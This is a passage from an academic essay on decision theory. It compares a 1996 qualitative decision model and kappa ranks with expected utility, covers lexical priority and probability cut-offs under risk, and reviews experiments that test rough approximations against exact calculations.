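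Probabilities spaced like this are big-stepped, as defined in the previous section. Dubois and Fargier also allow several situations to have the same probability, as in 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04. They prove that if one event is more possible than another, it is also more probable under any big-stepped distribution that keeps the order of the situations. Big-stepped probabilities can also distinguish between equally possible events. In this example, any two of the top three situations together are as possible as one of them, but twice as probable. *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, by Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, extends the refined criteria to sequences of decisions and shows that they are still based on expected utility.

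When a person's probabilities and utilities are spaced this steeply, the possibilistic criteria may therefore rank two options as tied when one is better, but they never rank the worse option higher. If we break the ties by comparing the remaining outcomes, the resulting rule ranks options by an ordinary expected utility.

The 1996 model doesn't have this property, however widely we space the numbers. Suppose the morning's only newspaper delivery may go to the north shop, the south shop or neither, and all three outcomes are plausible. It is raining, and the person needs her umbrella to reach the north shop but can reach the south shop under cover. Let N be the probability that the delivery goes to the north shop, multiplied by the value of a newspaper, and let c be the disutility of carrying the umbrella.

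- She can go to the north shop with her umbrella or stay at home. Getting a newspaper is plausible if she goes and unlikely if she stays, so under the model she should go. Expected utility agrees only if N is greater than c.
- She can go to both shops with her umbrella or only to the south shop without it. Getting a newspaper is plausible either way, so the umbrella decides, and under the model she should go only to the south shop. Expected utility agrees only if N is less than c.

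In both cases she would carry the umbrella for the same benefit, the chance of a newspaper from the north shop, so no assignment of probabilities and additive utilities can make both of the model's choices correct. In the previous section we found exact agreement when every goal has a probability of 0, one half or 1, but that cannot hold here, because two shops give her a better chance than one.

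The 1996 model can reverse a preference because of the way it breaks ties. Under the possibilistic criteria, adding the same prospect to both sides of a comparison can turn a preference into a tie but cannot reverse the preference, a property that Weng calls weak independence. In the 1996 model, adding the south shop to both options creates a tie on the newspaper, which the model then breaks using a less important goal that favors the option that was not preferred before.

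## Arguments about consistency

Philosophers have examined both of Bonet and Geffner's assumptions as principles of rational and moral choice, usually without mentioning the 1996 model. They call strict priority "lexical priority", meaning that no amount of the lesser consideration can make up for a loss of the greater. The standard example is that it is better to let any number of people have mild headaches than to kill one innocent person. Martin Smith notes in *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) that some philosophers consider this common sense and others reject it. What the principle requires is clear when the death is certain, but difficulties arise when the death is only possible.

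### Strict priority without a cut-off

Making the disutility of a death infinite can give it priority over headaches, but it also makes every risk of death equally bad, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. In an example of Martin Smith's, a patient will die without medicine, and a doctor has three medicines that all cure the disease but may cause a fatal reaction. The probability of the reaction is 20 per cent with one, 1 per cent with another and far lower with the third. If death has infinite disutility, all three have the same expected utility, so the doctor has no reason to choose the safest.

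In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) avoids this by giving each outcome two utilities, one for deaths and one for headaches. Lee-Stronach calculates the expected value of each and compares the options lexicographically, starting with deaths. The two riskier medicines score (−0.2, 0) and (−0.01, 0), and the safest of the three is the best choice.

But now any chance of a death outweighs any number of headaches. Suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. Driving scores (−0.0000001, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1), so you should stay at home. You should also stay at home if a million friends have headaches.

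The same thing happens with goals. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser benefits could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece if someone pays for their training. If every such chance takes priority, all charitable money should go to art schools and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

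One way to avoid this problem is to give the greater goal priority only when the result is certain. But almost nothing is certain, so the priority would almost never affect a decision. Huemer thinks the only other option is a cut-off probability, above which the greater goal takes priority and below which the lesser goals can outweigh it. The 1996 model works roughly this way.

### Two acts below the cut-off

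Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that a cut-off leads to inconsistent advice. Their example is a skier who is about to kill several people, perhaps without meaning to, and whom you can stop only by shooting. We can put numbers on a version with two skiers. Suppose that killing a skier who means no harm is wrong whatever the benefits, but that you may ignore the risk of doing so if it is below 5 per cent. Each skier threatens a different group of ten people and has an independent 4 per cent chance of meaning no harm.

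You may shoot the skier on the left, since 4 per cent is below the cut-off, and you may shoot the skier on the right for the same reason. But if you shoot both, the probability that you kill at least one person who meant no harm is

1 − 0.96² = 0.0784

This is above the cut-off, so you may not fire both shots, even though each is permissible whether or not you fire the other.

This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The reverse problem arises with goals to achieve something. Suppose two artists each have a 3 per cent chance of producing a masterpiece if you support them. Supporting either one is a mistake, because the chance is too small to take priority over poverty relief. But supporting both gives a 5.91 per cent chance of at least one masterpiece, which is large enough, so you ought to support both.

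The problem doesn't arise if the greater goal has a large but finite weight. Suppose killing a skier who means no harm is as bad as 100 ordinary deaths. Each shot then saves 10 lives and does expected harm equivalent to 0.04 × 100 = 4 deaths, for a net gain of 6 lives, and both shots together gain 12. Huemer recommends this solution, which gives up strict priority.

Kappa ranks also avoid the inconsistency. If killing someone who means no harm has kappa rank 1 for each shot, the minimum rule gives it rank 1 for the pair too, so both shots are permissible. But the ranks avoid the inconsistency only because they don't reflect how small risks add up, as in the earlier example of the yard with a hundred dogs.

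### Applying the cut-off to whole plans

A natural reply is to apply the cut-off to everything a person does rather than to each act separately. You would then be permitted to shoot one skier but not both, because the first shot would use up most of the permitted risk.

Huemer objects that this would rule out criminal courts. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to run more than a 5 per cent risk of punishing an innocent person, and a court convicts people only if their chance of being innocent is 1 in 20,000, a thousandth of that limit. After 1,026 convictions, the chance that the court has punished at least one innocent person is above 5 per cent. After a million, it is practically 100 per cent. A society would have to stop holding trials or set an absurdly high standard of proof.

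It is also unclear whose acts belong to the plan. If other people's acts count, every conviction anywhere makes the next one harder to justify. If only your own acts count, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. A jury that has already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would need to be about 99 per cent sure of guilt in its next case, while a new jury would need to be only 95 per cent sure.

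One could instead apply the cut-off to each potential victim. Courts could then continue, because no particular person runs a large risk of wrongful punishment. Huemer replies with an example in which the cut-off is 10 per cent and a soldier can end a war in several ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can have a computer choose one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. No resident of the ten cities runs a risk above 10 per cent, so the rule permits destroying a city but forbids shooting the man.

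Lee-Stronach thinks the inconsistency comes from an incomplete description of the decision. In the thesis's main example, an official may raise a speed limit to please passengers but must put the safety of pedestrians first. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that pedestrians will be careless only on weekdays and a 4 per cent chance that they will be careless only at weekends. The official can ignore each possibility separately but not the combined 8 per cent chance. Lee-Stronach replies that she must first decide what her priority protects, which determines how she should list the possibilities and so gives her a single answer. If she is concerned about particular groups, such as children who are out at weekends, she should list the possibilities separately. If she is concerned about whether anyone dies, she should combine them.

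This removes the contradiction from a single decision, but the answer then depends on which list is used, and neither the priority nor the cut-off determines that. It also doesn't help with the courts, where the decisions come one after another.

### A ceiling on the lesser goods

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that people who always put a life before headaches can handle risk with orthodox expected utility theory by changing their priority rule. Under the new rule, each further headache adds less disutility than the one before, and the total approaches a ceiling no higher than the disutility of a death.

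Suppose a death has a utility of −1,000 and the total for headaches approaches −50. No number of headaches is then as bad as a death. A 6 per cent risk of death lowers expected utility by 60, so preventing headaches can't justify it, however many there are. A 4 per cent risk lowers it by only 40, so preventing enough headaches can justify it. The limit on headaches acts as a cut-off at 50/1,000, or 5 per cent, but you don't ignore risks below it. A 4 per cent risk still lowers expected utility by four times as much as a 1 per cent risk. The cut-off follows from the requirement on lower goals that we derived earlier, that the deciding utility multiplied by the difference in probability must exceed the sum of the lower utilities.

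The practical effect of the priority therefore depends on the height of the ceiling. In Lee-Stronach's figures, saving a life is worth 10 and the ceiling for curing headaches is also 10. Curing enough headaches can then outweigh any less-than-certain chance of saving a life, so the priority makes almost no difference in practice.

The rule also works for pairs of acts. Suppose each of two trips carries a 4 per cent risk of a death, an expected loss of 40, and either trip alone would bring headache relief worth 45. One trip is then worthwhile. Two trips have an expected loss of 80, and the total relief cannot be worth more than 50, so you shouldn't make both. This doesn't violate Huemer's principle, which applies only when each act is right whether or not you do the other. That condition fails here, because once you have made one trip, the second can add at most 5 in relief.

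The drawback is that the importance of a headache depends on how many others there are. In one of Lee-Stronach's examples, a donor has $1,000 to give to one of two charities. One has a 1 per cent chance of saving a life, worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and the other is sure to cure headaches worth about 5. The donor gives to the headache charity and then receives another $1,000. If the headaches already cured count, the new money should go to the life-saving charity, because curing more headaches adds only about 0.001. It should go to the headache charity again if they don't count.

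Neither answer works as a general rule. If past acts never count, giving the money in instalments is worth more than giving it all at once, because each instalment is counted from zero. If they always count, the value of curing a headache today depends on how many headaches people have cured throughout history. Lee-Stronach suggests counting acts together when they affect the competing claims of the same people, but calls this only a sketch. Martin Smith objects to the ceiling itself because it gives different weight to different people's wellbeing, even though the thousandth sufferer's headache hurts as much as the first's.

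### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

The idea of a cut-off is much older than the debate about priority. In a 1777 essay, the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, proposed treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. Mortality tables showed that a man of 56 had roughly this chance of dying within a day, and Buffon observed that healthy men of that age don't worry about it.

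Buffon wanted to solve the St Petersburg paradox. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays you 2ⁿ ducats if this takes n tosses. Each possible length of the game adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 to the expected payment, so the total is infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. Buffon's cut-off excludes games longer than 13 tosses, because even a 14-toss game has a probability of only 1 in 16,384, which is below the cut-off. The game is then worth about 13 ducats.

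The modern argument for a cut-off concerns the same kind of case. *Expected Value Fanaticism* (Kosonen 2025) compares a charity that is certain to save one life with others that offer a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000, a 0.1 per cent chance of saving 10,000, and so on, down to a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷. Each long shot saves ten lives on average, so if utility is proportional to lives saved, expected utility theory favors even the last one over the certain rescue. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that people who follow the theory in such cases can needlessly end up poor or close to death. He would round very small probabilities down to zero whatever the stakes, and thinks the exact cut-off can reasonably differ from person to person.

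Lee-Stronach argues, more practically, that the best cut-off is the one that gives the highest expected value if you follow it as a rule, given your limited time and evidence. It can therefore be lower when more is at stake. But the thesis's own figures show that a cut-off can lead to the worse choice. Raising the speed limit has a 0.1 per cent chance of an outcome worth −1,000 for public safety, and keeping it has a 45 per cent chance of an outcome worth −2. The expected values for safety are −1 and −0.9, so keeping the limit is slightly safer. With a cut-off of about 1 per cent, the official ignores the possible disaster and raises the limit, even though safety is her top priority.

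Lee-Stronach concedes that more capable decision-makers might not need such a rule. Martin Smith thinks even an ideal decision-maker might need one. If preserving life has strict priority and every possibility counts, a headache never affects the decision, however long the decision-maker thinks.

### How finely to divide the outcomes

Any cut-off on the probability of outcomes requires a decision about what counts as one outcome. In another of Smith's examples, a friend has a headache and you have a pile of 10 million pills that look the same. Ten are poisonous and the rest are painkillers. The cut-off is 1 in 5 million.

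If "my friend takes poison" is one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million. This is above the cut-off, so you must not hand over a pill. If taking each of the ten poisonous pills is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and you can ignore them all. Expected utility is the same however you divide the outcomes, because the ten small terms add up to the one larger term.

Treating outcomes as one whenever they are equally bad can allow you to hand over a pill when up to ten people could die, but not when only one could. Suppose the first pill would kill one person, the second two, and so on up to ten. These outcomes differ in badness, so they count separately, and each is below the cut-off. Dividing outcomes as finely as possible is no better, because every pill in the pile then has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and you would have to ignore all the outcomes, including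 the good ones.

Lee-Stronach's cut-off uses odds instead. It excludes a possibility only when that possibility is much less probable than the most probable one, so at least one always remains. But what you can ignore still depends on how you divide the possibilities. If you count all 10 million pills separately, they are equally probable and you can ignore none of them. If you combine the painkillers into one possibility, each of the ten poisonous pills is about 10 million times less probable than that, and you can ignore all ten.

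Smith's solution is to judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would require. If a sober driver in a sound car kills someone on a short trip, something unusual must have happened, such as a brake failure. If you pick a pill at random and it is poisonous, there is nothing to explain. You may therefore ignore the risk of the drive but not the risk of the pills. After dropping the abnormal outcomes, Smith calculates with ordinary probabilities.

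Degrees of abnormality follow the same rules as Spohn's kappa ranks, including the minimum rule, so dividing an outcome into parts can't make every part more abnormal than the whole. Dividing a risk into parts therefore can't justify ignoring all of it. Smith proves that the advice stops changing once the division is fine enough.

This solution also has odd results. It implies that you must not hand over a pill from a pile containing a single poisonous one, even if the chance of choosing that pill is 1 in a billion. Yet you may drive to the pharmacy at a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times greater. Smith also acknowledges that a probable outcome can be abnormal, so the rule could permit someone to ignore it, and leaves this problem open.

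### Dominance, independence and exploitable choices

A cut-off can also lead people to choose an option that is worse by any reasonable standard. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Suppose the cut-off is 5 per cent, and compare two raffles:

- The first has 49 different prizes, worth 101, 102 and so on up to 149. You have a 1 per cent chance of winning each, and a 51 per cent chance of winning nothing.
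- The second has one prize, worth 50. You have a 49 per cent chance of winning it.

The first raffle dominates the second, since the chance of a prize is the same and even its worst prize is worth twice as much. But each prize in the first raffle has a probability below the cut-off, so someone who ignores such outcomes values the first raffle at 0 and the second at 24.5. Here too the problem comes from how we divide the outcomes. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) calls this weakness partition sensitivity.

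*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) shows that ignoring small probabilities violates continuity and independence. Continuity fails because values jump at the cut-off. With a cut-off of 5 per cent, a 4.9 per cent chance of 1,000 is worth nothing and a 5 per cent chance is worth 50, so no probability of winning 1,000 is exactly as good as a sure 10. Lehmann's weakened axioms permit some failures of continuity, but only when one prize is infinitely better than another.

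Ignoring unlikely outcomes can violate independence, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. Suppose a person ignores chances below 5 per cent. She prefers a 6 per cent chance of 1,000, worth 60, to a sure 10. Now suppose she will have this choice only if a coin lands tails, and otherwise gets nothing. Before the toss, the gamble is a 3 per cent chance of 1,000, which she ignores, and the sure 10 is a 50 per cent chance of 10, worth 5. Her preference has reversed, although the only change was to add the same 50 per cent chance of nothing to both options.

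This makes her exploitable. Before the toss she wants to take the sure 10 if the coin lands tails, but she can foresee that she will then choose the gamble. So if someone offers to remove the gamble for a fee of 1, she accepts, and ends up with 9 after tails and −1 after heads. She could have had 10 and 0 by refusing the offer and taking the sure 10 after tails. Kosonen concludes that people who ignore small probabilities are vulnerable to such arrangements, which philosophers call money pumps.

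She could protect herself by applying the cut-off to her whole plan and then sticking to it. But if the coin landed tails, she would have to refuse a gamble she would have accepted had there been no coin toss. As with the juries, the right choice would depend on risks that had already passed.

The arithmetic of the 1996 model doesn't produce this reversal. The coin landing tails and winning the gamble both have kappa rank 0, so the ranks sum to 0 and the prize counts as plausible both before and after the toss. The reversal appears only if the user works out the total probability of 3 per cent and classes that as unlikely. But working out total probabilities is also the remedy for the problem of many small hazards, so a user who corrects the model this way becomes exploitable.

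### The trilemma of Beckstead and Thomas

It may seem that we need only find a better way to ignore tiny probabilities. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), argue that every theory has an unwelcome consequence in such cases. Kosonen sets out their argument with their example of a person who has one year to live. The devil offers to replace that year with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten happy years and otherwise immediate death. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. The argument runs as follows:

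1. Each offer looks better than the one before, because the reward is ten times larger and the chance of getting it only slightly smaller. If ten times isn't enough, the devil can offer more.
2. "Better than" is transitive, so the last offer is better than the sure year.
3. After 50,000 offers, the chance of success is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1 in 10²¹. A person who accepts every offer will almost certainly die at once, although she could have stopped after ten offers with a 99 per cent chance of 10 billion years.

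Anyone who accepts the first two steps must accept the third, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Rejecting the first step is timidity, the view that at some point no reward, however large, makes up for a tiny increase in risk. Rejecting the second step means giving up transitivity.

Expected utility theory is reckless if utility has no upper limit. Any cut-off makes a theory timid, but it may not protect the person from the devil's offers. If her utility is proportional to years of life and she uses Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000, she accepts 9,205 offers and refuses the next because it would take her chance of survival below the cut-off, but by then she is almost certain to die.

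Under the 1996 model, her choice depends on how she applies it. Assuming that survival is the most important goal, a longer life is a lesser one, and "likely" means above 95 per cent, there are two cases. If she classes her total chance of survival, she accepts 51 offers and refuses the 52nd, which would lower that chance from likely to plausible. If she treats each offer as a separate unlikely danger, the total danger never rises above unlikely under the minimum rule, and she accepts all 50,000.

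Expected utility theory is also timid if utility has an upper limit. Suppose one year has a utility of 1/2, ten years 3/4, a hundred years 7/8, and so on towards a limit of 1. The person then accepts eight offers and stops with a 99.2 per cent chance of 100 million years. She becomes timid once her utility is within 0.1 per cent of the limit, because no reward can then make up for another 0.1 per cent of risk. She does not ignore any probabilities or violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But Kosonen notes that such a person may still make choices that look reckless if the limit is very high.

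Another objection to timidity is that it sometimes makes your choice depend on lives you can't affect. Suppose a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than a 1 per cent chance of saving 10, where the two chances depend on events that can't both happen. Suppose also that 10 lives on a distant planet will be saved if the first event happens, whatever you do. Counting everyone, you are now choosing between a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,010 lives and a 51 per cent chance of saving 10. If the distant planet shouldn't affect your choice, the first option is still better, so the larger reward makes up for the slightly lower chance. A timid theory has to deny this in some cases of this kind.

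A related argument uses dominance. Suppose you can save one life for certain or take a 28 per cent chance of saving four. If your gamble would succeed, no lives will be saved elsewhere. If it would fail, 1, 2 or 3 lives will be saved elsewhere, each with an overall probability of 24 per cent.

| Total lives saved | If you choose the certain rescue | If you choose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 24% |
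| 2 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 24% | 28% |

The gamble moves 4 percentage points of probability from the worst total to the best, so it dominates. If events elsewhere are irrelevant, the gamble is also better when considered alone. The same construction works for any probability, however small, if the prize is large enough, so this argument supports recklessness too.

But reckless theories have their own inconsistencies. Kosonen describes a person who holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game with a bonus of 1 added to every prize. She prefers a new St Petersburg game to any finite prize, and every possible prize is finite, so once she knows her prize she will pay $100 to exchange it for a new game without the bonus. Because she foresees this, she pays $50 now to make the exchange impossible, although she could have kept her ticket and paid nothing by declining every offer. The principle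 that events elsewhere don't matter also conflicts with dominance in some infinite games, unless the principle is restricted to events that are independent of one's own gamble. Kosonen considers the debate unresolved and says it is uncertain how much we can learn about finite cases from such infinite ones.

Christian Tarsney has proposed requiring only that people never choose a dominated option. If someone is uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the world contains, an option with higher expected utility often dominates, much as in the table. This happens less readily when the higher expected utility comes from a tiny chance of a huge prize. On this view, people must usually follow expected utility in ordinary decisions but are often free to refuse long shots.

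### Bounded utility and rare events

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky has the opposite worry, that expected utility theory gives rare catastrophes too little weight. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000), she argues that expected utility with bounded utility is "insensitive to rare events". As she defines the phrase, this does not mean that the theory ignores small probabilities.

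Let x be a function that gives the utility of an option in each possible state of the world, let y do the same for another option, and let W be a rule that gives each option a value. W is insensitive to rare events if for any x and y there is a number ε above 0, which may depend on x and y, such that

W(x) > W(y) if and only if W(x′) > W(y′)

for all x′ and y′ that equal x and y almost everywhere outside an event with a probability below ε. ("Almost everywhere" allows exceptions with a total probability of zero.) In other words, once we have fixed two options, there is some probability so small that no change to what happens in events rarer than that can reverse their order.

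Expected utility meets this definition when utilities are bounded. Suppose they lie within a range of width R, and x's expected utility exceeds y's by d. Changing what happens in an event of probability ε can alter each option's expected utility by at most Rε, and so the difference between them by at most 2Rε. If ε is below d/(2R), x stays better. If utilities are unbounded, a large enough change in a rare event can reverse any preference.

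Chichilnisky considers this insensitivity a defect when the rare event might be a catastrophe. Her alternative adds a second term to expected utility to give weight to events of arbitrarily small probability.

Unlike a cut-off, ε depends on the options. The closer they are in expected utility, the smaller ε must be, so no single probability is negligible in every decision.

The patient with the fatal disease, whose utilities range from −1,010 to 0, illustrates this. If the treatment works in 5 per cent of cases, its expected utility is 40 higher than that of doing nothing, so changes to events with a probability below 40/2,020, or about 2 per cent, cannot reverse the choice. If it works in only 1.5 per cent of cases, the difference is 5 and the limit falls to about 0.25 per cent. She should still accept the treatment, solely because of the 1.5 per cent chance of a cure.

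## Computer tests of the approximation

Examples such as the patient whose treatment will probably fail show that the approximation can go wrong, but not how often. To study this, several researchers had a computer solve each of many problems twice, once with a full calculation and once with a simplified one. They tested methods that share parts of the 1996 model, such as kappa ranks, rough utilities, and rules that use only the most important attribute, but none of them tested the whole model.

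### Diagnosing a car that won't start

In *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, a 1994 conference paper that later went online, Henrion, Provan and colleagues (2013) tested kappa ranks on diagnosing why a car won't start. They used a belief network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. It contains nine named faults, such as an empty tank or a bad battery, three catch-all causes for anything else, and ten things a mechanic can observe, such as whether the lights work.

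To make a test case, they chose one of the twelve causes as the true fault and gave the program the observations most likely to go with it. They then removed the observations one at a time, starting with the most expensive, until the only one left was that the engine wouldn't start. This produced 116 cases.

In each case, the score of the full calculation was the probability it gave to the true fault. For the simplified calculation, the researchers converted every probability in the network into a kappa rank, computed the rank of each fault, and kept only the faults with the lowest rank. The score was 1/n if the true fault was among the n faults that remained, and 0 otherwise.

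The average scores were almost identical, both rising from about 0.15 with one observation to about 0.47 with all ten. They didn't rise higher because the network can't distinguish some kinds of fault from each other.

The faults in the original network are very rare, with an average prior probability (the probability before any observations) of 0.036 per cent. To test whether this rarity affected the results, Henrion and colleagues multiplied the odds of every fault by factors of up to 1,000, giving six levels with averages of 0.036, 0.36, 1.75, 3.4, 8.9 and 21.4 per cent. The two methods scored about the same up to 3.4 per cent. At 8.9 and 21.4 per cent, kappa ranks scored much lower than the other method.

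This may be because the researchers read rank k as a probability of about 0.1 to the power k, so anything above 10 per cent has rank 0 and counts as unsurprising. When the average prior is 3.4 per cent, the most common fault has a prior of 9.1 per cent, which still counts as surprising. At the next higher average, its prior is 23 per cent, so it is unsurprising even before anyone examines the car. Henrion and colleagues concluded that kappa ranks suit the diagnosis of machines, where faults are rare, and perhaps some areas of medicine in which each disease has a prior below 1 per cent.

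### Why a larger ε worked better

The result also depends on ε, the small number that we raise to the power of the rank. Henrion and colleagues tried five values of ε on 72 of the cases. Values of 0.1 and 0.2 tied for the best score, and smaller values did worse, even though Spohn's theorem requires ε to be infinitesimal.

The reason is that a smaller ε makes each rank cover a wider range of probabilities. If ε is 0.1, each rank covers a factor of ten, so a fault with a probability of 0.0005 has rank 3 and one with a probability of 0.00002 has rank 4. If ε is 0.001, each rank covers a factor of a thousand, and both faults have rank 1. The minimum rule is more accurate with the smaller ε, but the ranks no longer distinguish the two faults, even though one is 25 times as probable as the other. In this network, the lost information mattered more than the gain in accuracy.

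The 1996 model is in a similar position, since it gives facts only the ranks 0 and 1. Every fault in the original network has a prior of 0.1 per cent or less, so the model would class them all as unlikely and equally surprising.

Darwiche and Goldszmidt also studied a car that won't start, but they compared the order in which the two methods ranked six faults. They did eight runs, one for each combination of two fuel gauge readings, lights that did or didn't work, and an engine that did or didn't turn over. With ε at 0.2, the kappa order matched the probability order in all eight if ties were broken the right way. This standard is generous because tied faults can be put in any order. In one run, the three most probable faults were all tied in the kappa ranking.

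With ε at 0.02, kappa ranks failed to put the most probable fault first in three runs. In all three, the gauge read empty and the full calculation gave an empty tank as the most probable fault, but kappa ranks put the fuel pump first. In one of these runs, they also put the battery and the alternator ahead of the empty tank. Darwiche and Goldszmidt traced the mistake to the part of the network that gives the probability of the engine starting under various conditions. For four combinations of conditions, the ranks show whether the engine should start when the larger ε is used, but with the smaller one, starting and not starting both have rank 0.

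### Evidence that accumulates

Kappa ranks agreed less well with probabilities on how strongly to believe in a fault. Darwiche and Goldszmidt compared using ranks throughout the calculation with calculating in probabilities and converting only the answers to ranks. With ε at 0.02, using ranks throughout implied in four of the eight runs that the fuel pump was bad, while the converted probabilities left the question open in those four.

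Such differences can arise when one cause has several effects. Suppose a car has a 4 per cent chance of a weak battery. Each of several symptoms appears with probability 0.8 if the battery is weak and 0.2 if it isn't, and the symptoms are independent given the state of the battery. As we observe more symptoms, a weak battery becomes more probable, and so does the next symptom.

| Symptoms observed | Probability of a weak battery | Probability of the next symptom | Belief about the next symptom, by kappa ranks |
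|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.22 | It will not appear |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | It will not appear |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.44 | No belief either way |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.64 | It will appear |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.75 | It will appear |

With ε at 0.2, a weak battery starts at rank 2, because its initial probability of 0.04 is 0.2². Each symptom adds 1 to the rank of a sound battery, so the two ranks are equal after two symptoms. After the third, the belief that the next symptom will appear has strength 1, and further symptoms do not strengthen it. The probability of the next symptom rises gradually towards 0.8, while the ranks move from disbelief to belief within two observations.

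### What a diagnosis leaves out

These experiments compare beliefs and do not include utilities. Darwiche and Goldszmidt expected the two methods to lead to similar repairs, because both ordered the faults similarly. The two researchers planned a separate study of decisions. Henrion and colleagues thought the choice of method would affect the quality of decisions less than it affected their scores.

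That is plausible if every mistake causes about the same loss. But suppose a loose fan belt has a probability of 90 per cent and missing it causes a loss of 1, while a fuel leak has a probability of 2 per cent and missing it causes a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 0.9 from missing the belt and 20 from missing the leak, so the mechanic should check for the leak first. A method that keeps only the most plausible fault would drop the leak but still score almost as well as the full calculation at finding the true fault.

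The approximation and the full calculation can also disagree about particular cars even when their average scores match. With all ten observations, an average of 1.21 faults remained in the plausible set. If the true fault had always been among them, the average score would have been at least 1/1.21, or 0.83. The actual average was about 0.47, so if both averages cover the same runs, the true fault was missing from the set in more than a third of them. The full calculation had the same average score but never reduced the probability of a possible fault to zero.

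### Adding utilities

*Order-of-Magnitude Influence Diagrams* (Marinescu and Wilson, 2012) tested rough utilities as well as rough probabilities in influence diagrams, which are belief networks that also contain decisions and utilities. It simplified both using Wilson's calculus, which reduces each number to a sign and a power of ε.

The worked example is a prospector who can pay for a seismic test before deciding whether to drill for oil. The best policy, with an expected utility of 42.75, is to buy the test and drill unless the result indicates almost no hope of oil. With ε at 0.1, this policy ties with drilling without the test, which has an expected utility of 20.00. Choosing the second policy would therefore lose more than half of the available value. With ε at 0.01, four policies tie. With ε at 0.001, all 128 possible policies tie, including paying for the test and drilling only if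 the result is bad.

Marinescu and Wilson then generated random problems with five decisions and varying numbers of uncertain events. For three quarters of the events, they drew the probabilities from a range meant to produce extreme values. Utilities were powers of ten from 1 to 100,000. All utilities were positive in one set of problems, and half were negative in the other set. They created 30 problems of each size and solved them with ε set to 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005.

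Because many policies tied for best under the rough calculation, they drew 100 of the tied policies at random and worked out the exact expected utility of each. They measured the error of a policy as

(v − v′) / v

where v is the expected utility of the truly best policy and v′ is that of the policy in question. They reported this error both for the median policy in the sample and for the best one.

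When all utilities were positive, the median policy lost less than 10 per cent with ε at 0.5, and considerably more at 0.05 and 0.005. The best policy in the sample lost almost nothing at any of the three values, so the rough calculation seldom excluded all the good policies. But finding the best policy in each sample required the exact numbers, which someone who needs a rough method doesn't have. The median error is a better guide to what such a person would lose by choosing among the tied policies at random.

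The utilities have six possible values, from 1 to 100,000, and lowering ε groups them into fewer ranks. With ε at 0.5, all six have different ranks. At 0.05, only four ranks remain, because 1 and 10 share a rank and so do 10,000 and 100,000. At 0.005, only three remain, and utilities of 1, 10 and 100 count as equal.

Errors were much larger when the problems mixed gains and losses, and they varied by two or three orders of magnitude, especially at the two smaller values of ε. Marinescu and Wilson explain that the tied policies differed greatly in true value in these cases. The error measure probably exaggerates the problem, because it divides by the expected utility of the best policy. That utility can be close to zero when gains and losses nearly cancel, so a modest loss of expected utility can produce a very large measured error.

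The 1996 model breaks ties between policies using lesser goals, not at random. The experiment doesn't show whether that would help. Each problem also had a single utility function of five variables, with a separate random utility for every combination of their values, rather than a sum of utilities over goals.

### Frequent agreement and small losses

Psychologists have run similar tests on much simpler rules. In 1980 Warren Thorngate tested ten rules on simulated choices among two, four or eight gambles, each with two, four or eight outcomes. Most of the rules, including some that ignored probabilities, regularly picked the gamble with the highest expected value and almost never picked the worst.

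Johnson and Payne (1984), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, repeated this work with a second measure. Thorngate had counted how often a rule finds the best option, which treats a near miss as no better than a terrible choice. Johnson and Payne also calculated how much of the possible improvement over a random choice the rule achieves:

share of gain = (rule's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

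where each term is an average expected value. The share is 1 for the full calculation and 0 for choosing at random.

Two of their rules resemble parts of the 1996 model. The equiprobable rule treats all outcomes as equally likely, much as the model treats all plausible chances as equal. The most-likely rule considers only each gamble's most probable outcome, an extreme form of the model's neglect of less likely outcomes.

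Johnson and Payne also added gambles with more unequal probabilities. Thorngate's method had generated probabilities that were similar to one another, so ignoring them did little harm. Johnson and Payne also ran versions without gambles that another gamble in the set stochastically dominates, since almost any sensible rule avoids these. The table gives their results for choices among eight gambles, where choosing at random finds the best one about 13 per cent of the time.

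| Gambles | Equiprobable: finds the best | Equiprobable: share of gain | Most-likely: finds the best | Most-likely: share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar probabilities | 65% | 88% | 48% | 72% |
| Unequal probabilities | 46% | 71% | 62% | 93% |
| Similar probabilities, none dominated | 21% | 23% | 38% | 56% |
| Unequal probabilities, none dominated | 20% | 13% | 55% | 77% |

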